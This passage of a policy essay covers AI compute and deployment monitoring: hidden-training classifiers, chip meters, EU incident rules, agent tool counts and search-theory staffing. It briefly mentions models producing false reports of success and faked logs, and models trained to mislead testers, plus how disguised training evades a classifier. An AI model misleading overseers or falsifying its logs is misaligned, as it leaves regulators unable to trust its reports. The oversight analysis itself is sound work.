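This can work because processing the same text takes roughly three times as much energy in training as in running a model. A running model processes the text and produces an answer. Training includes the same step, then works backwards through all the model's weights to calculate how each should change, which takes about twice as much calculation as the first step. A customer can change when the chips do this extra work but can't avoid it.

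Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of chip. In 867 of them, the chips were training a model, and in 421 of those the researchers had disguised the training as something else. The other jobs included running language models, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. These were the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs sorted correctly (accuracy) | 98.2% |
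| Training that the classifier caught (recall) | 98.9% |
| Other work that it wrongly flagged as training (false positives) | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, on average | 95.2% |
| Detection of new disguises by an opponent who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43–87% |

The last row is close to a worst case, comparable to a spy stealing the regulator's software. The classifier did best on training that used several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of it. That is encouraging because any run near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips. But the largest machines in the experiment had only eight chips, and nobody has published a comparable test on a full-sized cluster.

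The results are also reliable only if nobody has tampered with the counters. A customer who rents chips normally can't alter readings that the cloud company takes from its own machines. A developer that owns its machines could alter the readings, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust them, and that hardware does not yet exist in a usable form. So the classifier, like customer checks, is most useful at companies that rent chips to others, including the suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic.

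### When hidden training is rare

Even a 3% error rate could produce an unmanageable number of false alarms in a real data center. Suppose a cloud company excludes every job that its customer has openly described as training. Of the 100,000 jobs that remain, 1 in 1,000 is hidden training.

| | Number of jobs | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 100 | 99 |
| Other work | 99,900 | 3,057 |
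| Total | 100,000 | 3,156 |

Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms, about 3%, are true. The classifier performed exactly as well as it did in the experiment, where 97.4% of its alarms were true, but 62% of the jobs in the experiment were training, so there was far less other work to flag by mistake. If each alarm took an hour to follow up, one person would need about 20 months to check them all.

The classifier can be set to raise an alarm only above a higher confidence threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud companies to prefer a high threshold, to avoid bothering honest customers, and regulators to prefer a lower one. But for half of the alarms in this example to be true, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of what it was, without the classifier missing any more training. The paper does not show that this is possible.

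Looking only at large jobs is more promising. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and few jobs are close to that size. If the cloud company ignored jobs using fewer than 500 chips, and 1 in 20 of the remaining jobs were hidden training, about 63% of the alarms would be true. The company would miss small training runs, including ones that adapt an open-weight model for crime, but no one could realistically follow up on all of those.

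A second check would also help if it used different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 94 of the 3,057 false ones, so about half of the remaining alarms would be true. Running a similar program on the same counters would not achieve this, because both programs would probably mistake the same jobs for training. The customer's file would be better evidence, since it could show that a flagged customer is a film studio, which was probably rendering a film.

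### Power, location and meters on the chip

If a developer owns its data center, the electricity supply may be the best evidence an outsider can get. Suppose an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling. A site with 29,000 of them, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would then use about 40 megawatts. The local power company would know about a customer that large years in advance, since it would probably have to build a new connection. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data center.

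Power use is a much weaker guide to what the machines are doing. Climate simulations and financial models, like AI training, keep chips busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often regulators using power readings alone would mistake such work for AI training, and argues that they need those error rates before they base decisions on power use. Small jobs don't show up in power readings at all. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

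Location is useful for finding smuggled chips. One way to check it is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 200 kilometres away, while one in Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer is less informative because a busy network might have delayed it.

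But someone on another continent can use a chip that is where it should be, which is the reason for the remote-access rule. Rahman and Tajdari similarly consider registers of chips and their locations insufficient unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

The most direct solution would be a meter on the chip that counts operations and can't be altered. One design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use less than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The circuits would take up little room, but somebody has to design them and then replace the chips now in use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become common enough. If chip makers began in January 2027, a monitor could start relying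 on these meters between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. H100s already have counters that track operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine may be able to interfere with them.

### Running models on rented chips

So far, compute monitoring has focused on training. But most of the harm from AI comes from models that are already running, and running a model takes far less compute than training it.

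The 750 H100s from the earlier calculation would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could run a finished one straight away. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it writes, so one that uses 100 billion weights at a time needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the chips reach 10% of their top speed, which allows for the inefficiency of running models, they can produce about 375,000 tokens a second. That is enough to run 7,500 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is faster than any human typist. These figures are rough, but they show why a limit of 758 chips is not absurdly low. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule is meant to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

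What a cloud company can see depends on the service it sells. A company that runs a model itself and lets customers send it requests can log and screen those requests much as a developer can.

Others rent out bare machines, and the customer chooses and installs the model. The cloud company knows the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours, the power used and the amount of network traffic, but it normally doesn't see the conversations. The classifier could probably establish that the chips were running a model rather than training one, but power use wouldn't show whether the model was writing phishing emails or recipes, since both take about the same amount.

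More detailed readings can reveal a little more. A system called WAVE can tell families of running models apart with 87–93% accuracy, but according to Rahman and Tajdari, it makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which no customer would accept. Knowing the model's family also wouldn't reveal what the customer was asking it to do.

For bare machines, compute records are poor for discovering misuse but good for tracing it. Suppose that agents on rented chips break into a hospital's network. The hospital finds the address that the attack came from, a lead that Hugging Face did not have in July, and contacts the cloud company that owns the address. If the company has checked its customers properly, it can identify the attacker's account within hours and shut down the machines. If it accepted a false name and a prepaid card, it can still shut them down, but the attacker can start again elsewhere.

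This also means that customer checks can be worthwhile even if they never raise an alarm, so a monitor that judged them only by how many suspicious customers they found would undervalue them. They don't help when someone runs a model on a private machine, because no compute provider is involved to check the user.

### The privacy objection

Banks, hospitals and law firms keep confidential information on rented machines, and many AI developers rent from companies that compete with them. These customers would object strongly if a cloud company inspected their work on a government's behalf. If they expect the company to read their files, some will also move to countries where cloud companies don't, and the monitor will no longer be able to track them.

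Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as an answer to this, since power and temperature readings contain no text from anyone's documents. Neither do Egan and Heim's chip-hour totals. Both methods seem much less intrusive than looking at the customer's code if the goal is only to tell whether a chip is training a model.

But readings without content can still reveal secrets. A competitor would want to know that a developer had started a three-month run on 30,000 chips in October. Physical signals can reveal even more. In an earlier experiment that Rahman and Tajdari mention, researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Nine readings a second are far less detailed, but "privacy-preserving" refers only to how the classifier uses its readings, and somebody else might use them differently. A cloud company could reduce this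 risk by running the classifier on its own premises, passing on only the alarms and deleting the readings after a few weeks.

False alarms are also a privacy problem. In the example above, 3,057 innocent jobs would be flagged, and the cloud company could clear them only by asking customers what they had been doing. Ignoring small jobs would spare most of these customers the questions. The remote-access rule similarly starts at 758 chips, so it doesn't cover a student who rents one H100 for a weekend.

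A reasonable arrangement would require more information only as the reasons for concern got stronger. Cloud companies would total each customer's chip-hours, as they already do for billing. Customers above a certain size would have to identify their owners and explain their purpose. A cloud company would look at code or conversations only with the customer's agreement or under a court order. If the customer rents bare machines, even a court order might produce very little, because the conversations may exist only in the customer's logs, which the customer can delete.

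## Watching deployed systems

Once a system is in use, a monitor can find out what people ask it to do, how it responds and what happens afterwards. Compute records contain almost none of this information, and a developer can only try to predict it from tests. But the evidence is scattered among the company that runs the model, the organisations that deploy it and the people it affects.

### Who sees what

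Suppose a travel agency builds an agent on a hosted model to rebook passengers when airlines cancel flights. One night the agent books a man who needs to reach San Jose, California, onto a flight to San José, Costa Rica. Nothing looks wrong in the developer's log, which contains a request and a valid booking. The agency learns of the mistake the next morning, when the man asks for a refund, but only he knows that he missed his sister's wedding.

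A developer's logs are most useful for finding patterns across many accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its service to try to hack about thirty organisations, and had got into a few. By the company's account, staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how far it went. They closed accounts as they identified them, and informed affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic could see that one group was behind all the attacks, which no victim could see from its own network. The logs were an unreliable record of what the hackers had achieved, though, because the model's output sometimes included false reports of success.

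Agents make logs harder to interpret. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that it has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same task. An AI travel agent might send forty requests to rebook one passenger, and the model's developer might not be able to tell that they are connected.

The agency can connect them because it runs the agent and has the complaints and refunds. But it sees only its own customers, so it can't tell whether other agencies have the same problem.

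### Hazards that show only in use

Some hazards depend so much on who uses a system, and for what, that the developer's tests and compute records are unlikely to reveal them.

| Hazard | Why it doesn't show earlier | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A system reaches people it wasn't designed for, such as children | The developer doesn't know who will use it | Deployer, parents, teachers |
| Answers get worse as circumstances change | They were right when the developer tested them | Deployer |
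| A screening tool rejects one group unfairly | The result depends on the deployer's data and settings | Deployer, or a researcher who compares many applicants |
| A user becomes unhealthily attached to a chatbot | It develops over months | Developer or deployer, relatives, doctors |
| Many agents overload the same service | Each agent behaves acceptably in its own test | Whoever runs the service |
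| A criminal uses a downloaded model | The developer has no log | Victim, bank, police |

The risk that AI agents will overload a service is still mostly theoretical. Agents that can make phone calls might flood an emergency line, for example, or many financial agents might withdraw money from a bank at once. This risk is a reason to monitor the places where agents interact, including websites and payment systems, as well as the companies that build the agents.

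An unfair screening tool is difficult to detect even for the people it harms. A rejected rental applicant knows about their own rejection but may not know how the landlord treated anyone else. Detecting the unfairness requires comparing hundreds of decisions, and the deployer, who has the records, may not want to compare them.

### Why monitoring is difficult in practice

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing center, published a report on these problems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three workshops with government and outside experts and on 87 papers. It collects opinions and examples but does not measure how common each difficulty is.

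They divided monitoring into six kinds, according to what the monitor wants to know:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service keeps running reliably.
- **Human factors:** how people and the system affect each other.
- **Security:** whether attackers can exploit or misuse it.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and policies.
- **Large-scale impacts:** what it does to people's wellbeing more widely.

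Checking functionality is harder than it sounds because a deployer needs correct answers to compare with the system's. These often arrive late, are expensive to get or never become available. A travel agency hears about a wrong booking within a day. A landlord never learns whether the applicants he turned away would have paid their rent, so he can't calculate how often his screening tool was wrong about them.

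Records are often incomplete too. One task may leave traces on several companies' machines, and engineers struggle to piece them together. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer may have no record of it. A pop-up survey doesn't fill the gap. Workshop participants expected most people to ignore it and the unhappy ones to answer.

Even when a record exists, the holder may not be free to share it. Logs can contain personal data, and developers promise their business customers confidentiality. A developer can publish summaries instead, but a summary detailed enough to explain an incident may also identify the user. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, also can't establish for certain what a user intended.

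Participants also described weak incentives. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and a company gains little by reporting an incident. Qualified staff are scarce, and one participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve a simple field study. Some participants didn't know what their organisation would do with a warning. Sidhu and colleagues also consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap.

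Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to get. NIST's own evidence contains a hint of it. Human factors made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. If so, a monitor guided by published research would know more about attacks on chatbots than about how ordinary conversations affect people.

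### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers", the companies that put a model or system on the market under their own name. A model's provider is usually its developer, but the provider of a complete system may be a different company, such as one that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model.

The Act's duties depend on whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and whether a system is "high-risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model above its compute threshold. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring, or because it is part of a product covered by safety law.

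| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Track and report serious incidents | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | It stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it |
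| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | The national market surveillance authority |

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025. Articles 72 and 73 formally took effect with most of the Act on August 2, 2026. But *Article 113*, the Act's timetable, which the EU amended in July 2026, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from December 2, 2027, and to products from 2028.

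Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks legislation, lists Articles 72 and 73 as already applying to high-risk systems in products. That fits the date on which the two articles took effect, but it is hard to see how an authority could enforce them before the rule that defines which systems are high-risk applies. Article 55 is therefore the only one of the three that clearly binds anyone today.

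Deployers will also have to report any serious incident they identify, first to the provider and then to the authorities. This duty is in Article 26, which is among the postponed rules.

Some high-risk systems may remain exempt from the rules even after the new dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool that went on sale in 2026 could still be used to choose between job applicants in 2029 without its provider having to report anything under Article 73.

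Companies also lack instructions. The European Commission took comments on its draft guidance on Article 73 until November 7, 2025. According to Hunton's summary, the draft treats misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible malfunctions. The Commission still has to publish guidance on the plans that Article 72 requires, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to analyse their data but gives them no method.

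**What counts as serious.** A malfunction becomes a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition and notes that companies find many of its terms vague. The results are:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
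- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition leaves out near misses, however alarming. It also leaves out a power cut that darkens a city for six hours, if the power returns and nobody suffers serious harm. If a billing system overcharges 500,000 households by €4 each, they lose €2 million in total, but it is unclear whether such small individual losses count as serious harm to property. The OECD's definition includes harm to communities, which the EU's doesn't mention.

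A serious injury can also fall outside the reporting duties because of the type of system that caused it. The pharmacy customer's hospital stay would count as serious harm to health, but the chain's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. The model's provider would have to report the case under Article 55 only if the model posed systemic risk and the provider had somehow learned of the hospital stay.

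Providers of models with systemic risk have a detailed reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, apparently even if no one is hurt. The EU could therefore learn of a theft within days, while California has no right to a report until the theft leads to an injury.

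### Counting the tools that agents use

A monitor can also study what AI agents are equipped to do. A language model on its own can only produce text. To send an email or move money, it needs a tool, which is software that carries out its instructions. Many developers publish their tools, so anyone can count them without asking a company for its logs.

In *How are AI agents used?*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) looked for tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers package these tools in programs called MCP servers, which usually offer several tools each. A calendar server might have one tool that reads appointments and another that deletes them.

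Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. He found 73,338 possible servers and used a language model to discard those that weren't real servers or didn't describe their tools clearly. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The language model then sorted the tools by what they did. People with graduate degrees in machine learning checked samples of its work and agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool read information, helped an agent reason or took an action.

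Stein estimated use from download counts, which existed for only 3,854 of the servers. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Share of downloads that were tools for taking action | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads that were general-purpose tools, such as web browsers | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
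| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Most tools were for fairly mundane work. Software development and other computing tasks accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. But finance had more action tools for high-stakes jobs than expected from Stein's overall pattern. According to AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, the institute worked with the Bank of England on the project. A financial regulator could treat the growth in payment tools as an early sign and follow up with interviews or a request for usage data.

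The method can detect new uses early. Somebody published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic offered one to its users and eight months before OpenAI did. Interviews with companies give much more detail, but Stein expects interviews to detect a new use months or a year later.

On one of the two sites that supplied download counts, 13 servers accounted for 79% of downloads. A small team could examine 13 servers closely, but a rarely downloaded payment tool may be more dangerous than a popular tool for looking up documentation.

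As with open-weight models, download counts are only a rough guide to use. They omit private tools, which probably include many of the most consequential ones, such as a bank's internal systems.

The rise in action tools also depends on the assumption that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Stein assumed this because he had downloads for servers but not for individual tools. If 100 people install a server with one tool for reading and three for making changes, 75% of the counted use is action, even if all 100 people only read. The trend towards action is probably real, because much of it comes from tools for controlling browsers and computers, but the 65% is a rough figure.

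More important for a monitor, the count doesn't show what agents use the tools for. An agent can use the same browser tool to buy a train ticket or to download malware. The list of tools will reveal less about what agents are doing as they switch from specialised tools to general ones, or if they start writing their own tools as needed. At that point a monitor would need records of what agents did, from developers, deployers or the websites the agents visited.

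### Compute thresholds and agents

Stein's study supports an argument that two social scientists, Matias and Zhang, made in October 2026 in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like California's law, the act selects developers partly by the resources they use for training.

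Matias and Zhang argue that a rule based on training compute can't account for agents, because giving a finished model access to a bank account doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. Two companies could use identical models, one to suggest recipes and the other to pay suppliers without asking anyone. The rule would treat both models the same, even though a mistake by the second could empty an account. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works.

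They also want incident reports from the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't observe what happens after people download it. In their most worrying example, University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself from one device to another) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released something similar, the first records of it would be on the infected machines, not in any developer's service logs.

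The same difficulty appears in the NIST report, where one participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Developers of such models cite this difficulty in their own defence. The AI Alliance, which campaigned for open-source developers, said it would be infeasible for them to monitor downstream use and report incidents within 72 hours, as an earlier version of New York's bill would have required. The Alliance was right that developers couldn't have done this, but the information would still be worth having, and the obvious solution is to ask the people who run the models for it.

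New York's law goes a small way towards this. Its new oversight office must let the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the law uses the same narrow definition of these incidents as California's, which would not cover a travel agency's AI agent booking fifty wrong flights.

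Training compute has one practical advantage over the criteria that Matias and Zhang prefer, because it is a single number. An agent's autonomy depends on its configuration, which a user can often change in a minute. Lawmakers would struggle to write a precise rule about something so changeable, but a monitor can be less precise because it only has to decide where to look. It could start with agents that spend money or control equipment without a person's approval, whatever model they use.

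Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. The faked logs in the Hugging Face breach support this warning. This is another reason to collect evidence from deployers, since records such as the agency's bank statement are harder for a model to falsify than its own log.

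### The burden on deployers

The main objection to reporting from the whole supply chain is the number of people it would involve. AI has millions of deployers, including dentists, schools and small shops. If one million of them each filed one report a year, and an official spent three hours on each, the reports would take 3 million hours. That is a year's work for about 1,700 full-time staff, while the two units of the EU AI Office that deal with compliance and with the most advanced models have 71 staff.

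Few of these deployers could recognise a fault in a model. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to answer patients' questions, and 1% of its conversations contain a wrong answer. The developer then updates the model, and the rate doubles to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the clinic would have to check *n* conversations from before the update and another *n* from after it:

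n ≈ 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 7.84 follows from the 80% and the 5%. If the clinic has 200 conversations a month, it will need almost a year after the update to collect enough of them, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

Within about eight hours, a developer that serves a thousand such clinics would have enough conversations to detect a trend in wrong answers. But it doesn't know that this clinic closes on Wednesdays or that Dr Patel has retired, so it would need somebody to tell it which answers were wrong. The clinic can recognise a wrong answer, but it has too few conversations to detect a trend.

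The burden argument is therefore strong against making every deployer monitor and diagnose its own systems, but weaker against asking deployers to report what they happen to notice. In many countries, a doctor can report a suspected side effect without proving that the drug caused it. A clinic could likewise report what the assistant told a patient and what happened next, and leave others to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the clinic's instructions or an old price list. Matias and Zhang themselves ask for infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting and for common standards on what a report should contain.

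Small deployers could have lighter duties while others have heavier ones. A hospital group that lets an agent change prescriptions could reasonably be required to keep logs, check samples of them and report near misses, because mistakes can kill people and the group has staff who can judge the agent's answers. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu could have no duties.

If the model is hosted, deployers could send most of their reports to its developer, which would pass serious cases and unusual patterns to the authorities. Officials would have much less to read, but the developer would decide what to pass on. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to compare the reports with, so an independent body would have to receive them.

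Officials can't rely on deployers to report deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who uses voice cloning is also a deployer and won't report himself. Officials would instead have to rely on victims, banks and phone companies, who may be able to describe the fraud in detail without knowing that it involved an AI system.

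## Dividing a limited monitoring budget

Suppose a regulator has hired 40 people, about as many as the EU AI Office's two main supervision units expect to add during 2027, and must decide how to divide them among monitoring developers, compute and deployments. The best division depends on where hazards are likely to appear first and how easy they are to find in each place. The regulator can roughly estimate where they will appear first from how widely they are spread.

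The US Navy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it needed an efficient way to find enemy submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory of optimal search to the Navy's work on this. The US Coast Guard still plans rescues with software based on that theory.

### The search model

Assume that the next serious hazard will first show at one of the three places. For each place, let *p* be the probability that the hazard shows there, *e* the effort the monitor spends there, and *a* how readable the place is. If the hazard is there, the monitor's chance of finding it is:

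1 − exp(−a·e)

This formula assumes that each unit of effort has the same chance of finding any given hazard that the monitor has missed. If a = 0.5, one unit of effort finds 39% of the hazards at that place. A second unit finds 39% of the remaining 61%, which brings the total to 63%. Each unit adds less than the one before because fewer hazards remain.

The monitor wants to divide a fixed total effort so that this sum is as large as possible:

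p₁(1 − exp(−a₁e₁)) + p₂(1 − exp(−a₂e₂)) + p₃(1 − exp(−a₃e₃))

A little more effort at a place raises the sum at a rate of p·a·exp(−a·e). The rate equals p·a when nobody is working there yet, and falls as people are added. If one more hour would achieve more at developers than at compute, the monitor should move someone from compute to developers, and keep doing so until the two rates are equal. A place where even the first hour would achieve less than this common rate should get nobody. Hong gives a general solution, which here becomes:

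e = (1/a) × ln(p·a ÷ λ), or zero if p·a is below λ

λ is the common rate, and the monitor picks the value that makes the efforts add up to its budget.

### A worked example

Suppose the regulator divides its 40 people into ten teams of four, with each team counting as one unit of effort, and that a is 0.5 for developers, 0.3 for compute and 0.1 for deployments. These values are invented, but their order is plausible because developers have detailed logs, compute records show that chips are busy but rarely why, and the evidence from deployments is scattered among many organisations.

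Suppose first that hazards are concentrated at developers, with p = 0.7 there, 0.2 at compute and 0.1 at deployments. The table shows how many percentage points each additional team would add to the chance of finding the hazard.

| Team | Developers | Compute | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 27.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 16.7 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 3rd | 10.1 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 4th | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
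| 5th | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 6th | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 7th | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The ten largest numbers are the first six for developers and the first four for compute. The exact solution is almost the same, with 6.0 units for developers, 4.0 for compute and none for deployments. Monitoring with this split finds the hazard 80% of the time. Deployments get nothing, even though one hazard in ten shows there first, because a team monitoring them would find so little.

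The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With these numbers, a monitor with fewer than 3.5 units should spend everything on developers, and only one with more than about 13 should spend anything on deployments. A very small office, like the American testing center, is therefore more justified in watching only frontier developers than a large one is.

Now suppose that most hazards show first in deployments, so that p = 0.2 for developers, 0.2 for compute and 0.6 for deployments. The best split is about 2.2, 2.0 and 5.9, and it finds only 49% of hazards. Deployments now get the most effort, although p·a is still higher for developers (0.10 against 0.06). The regulator should send its first team to developers, but the gains from adding more teams there soon shrink, while many teams can do useful work in a place that is hard to read.

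The regulator would find many more hazards if it made deployments easier to inspect, for instance by getting deployers to keep records in a common format. If that raised *a* for deployments from 0.1 to 0.3, the regulator would find 72% of hazards instead of 49%, and the best split would hardly change. To match that by hiring, it would need about 19 units instead of ten.

### Where the formula is too simple

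De Guenin (1961) recognised in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that the exponential formula suits some searches better than others. The formula assumes that the first hour of searching is the most productive. But an evaluator who arrives at a developer may spend the first month learning how the company's systems work and find nothing. In that case, splitting a team evenly between two companies could be worse than sending the whole team to one.

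The formula also doesn't account for limits on access, because it implies that enough effort will eventually find everything. A monitor with no right to see a company's logs could hire a hundred more people and still not find what is in them. If a developer's records show only 60% of its hazards, the monitor should multiply *p* for developers by 0.6 before dividing the budget.

Much of search theory also assumes that searchers can divide their effort as finely as they like, according to the operations research society INFORMS (2017). A regulator can't send a fifth of a team to a data center, although it can send one team for a fifth of the year.

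### Hedging when the spread is uncertain

If the regulator thinks the two spreads are equally likely to be right, it can average their probabilities and solve the problem once using those averages, which are 0.45 for developers, 0.2 for compute and 0.35 for deployments.

| Effort on developers, compute and deployments | Found if hazards are mostly at developers | Found if hazards are mostly in deployments |
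|---|---|---|
| 6.0, 4.0, 0 (best for developers) | 80% | 33% |
| 2.2, 2.0, 5.9 (best for deployments) | 60% | 49% |
| 4.3, 2.8, 2.9 (hedged) | 76% | 44% |

The hedged plan loses about five points whichever spread turns out to be right, while a regulator that picks one of the other plans and guesses wrong loses 16 or about 20. The hedged plan loses less because it mostly gives up the last teams at each place, which were finding very little.

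However, if the regulator gives the deployment-heavy spread less than about a one-in-seven chance, hedging isn't justified, and the best allocation in the model still assigns nobody to deployments. The regulator can check whether that is a mistake by holding back a small part of the budget for random checks, which the model doesn't include.

The regulator could also hedge by letting advocates of each spread draw up a plan and giving half the staff to each plan. Here the result would be almost identical to the hedged plan, but the two methods can differ a lot when the estimates are more extreme. In one of Hong's examples, one analyst is 99% sure that a lost object is in the first of two areas, and another puts the chance at 17%. The first analyst's opinion gets three-quarters of the weight. Averaging the probabilities gives 78.5%, but dividing the effort between the analysts' separate plans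 has the same effect as being about 95% sure. Hong shows that dividing the effort does better than averaging if the object is in the first area, but much worse if it is in the second. A monitor who divides staff this way should therefore be wary of giving a large share to whoever sounds most certain.

Researchers who look for invasive species have borrowed a related idea from finance. *There is no silver bullet* divides surveillance among regions much as an investor divides money among assets with uncertain returns. But Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn that optimal biosecurity portfolios are vulnerable to severe uncertainty about how a species behaves. The AI estimates here are far less certain than most of those in ecology, so a regulator should trust the general shape of the hedged plan but not its exact figures.

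### When two places show the same hazard

The model assigns each hazard to one place, but some hazards leave records in two. A thief who copies an AI model's weights from a rented data center may appear in the developer's access logs and in the host's traffic records. If the regulator watches both the developer and the host closely, it spends part of its effort finding the same theft twice.

*Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in Florida's orange groves. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease spread by an insect, reached the state by 2005 and devastated its citrus industry within a decade. The researchers divided Florida into one-kilometre squares and simulated 1,000 epidemics, each running until 1% of the state's citrus was infected. They then used a program to search for the 20 squares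 where inspecting 50 trees a year would most often catch the disease before that point.

The program's plan spread the inspections over eight clusters and had a 97% chance of catching the disease in time. Drawing the squares by a lottery that favoured risky ones worked less well. Inspecting the 20 squares with the highest risk was the worst of the three plans. The neighbours of a risky square tend to be risky too, so this plan sent the inspectors to a few small areas, where they would mostly learn the same thing. A 95% chance of catching the disease in time would have cost $8,859 a year with the program's method and $19,282 with the best of the conventional methods.

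The researchers scored each plan on further runs of the same simulation that the program's plan was designed for, which favours that plan. They also tested errors in their assumptions about how often and where the disease arrives. The program's plan stayed ahead unless the true arrival rate was at least 3,200 times the assumed rate. They didn't test errors about how the disease spreads after it arrives.

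The best plan also depended on how well inspectors could recognise an infected tree. Spreading inspections out was best when they nearly always could, but repeated visits to the riskiest areas were better when they usually missed infections. Mastin and colleagues explain this using three patches of trees, and the same arithmetic applies to a developer, its cloud host and a deployer.

Suppose three hazards are equally likely. Two would show at both the developer and the host, and the third only at the deployer. The monitor has the budget for two inspections, each with probability *s* of spotting a hazard that shows at the inspected site.

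- Inspecting the developer and the host finds the hazard with probability 2(1 − (1 − s)²) ÷ 3.
- Inspecting the developer and the deployer finds it with probability *s*.

If s = 0.9, doubling up where the risk is highest finds 66% and spreading out finds 90%, even though spreading out includes the deployer, the least risky of the three. If s = 0.3, doubling up finds 34% and spreading out finds 30%. The two are equal at s = 0.5. Inspectors should therefore spread out unless they miss more than half of the problems in the places they inspect.

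Overlap can also change the best split in the larger model. In the earlier spread, 70% of hazards show at developers and 20% are assigned to compute. If that 20% also show in developers' logs, and are as readable there as other hazards, the best split changes from 6.0 teams on developers, 4.0 on compute and none on deployments to 8.0 on developers, none on compute and 2.0 on deployments.

That result depends on the developer's logs being honest and complete, which they weren't in the Hugging Face breach. A power company's bill is useful because the developer didn't write it. Before the regulator moves staff away from monitoring compute, it should check whether the two records could both be wrong for the same reason.

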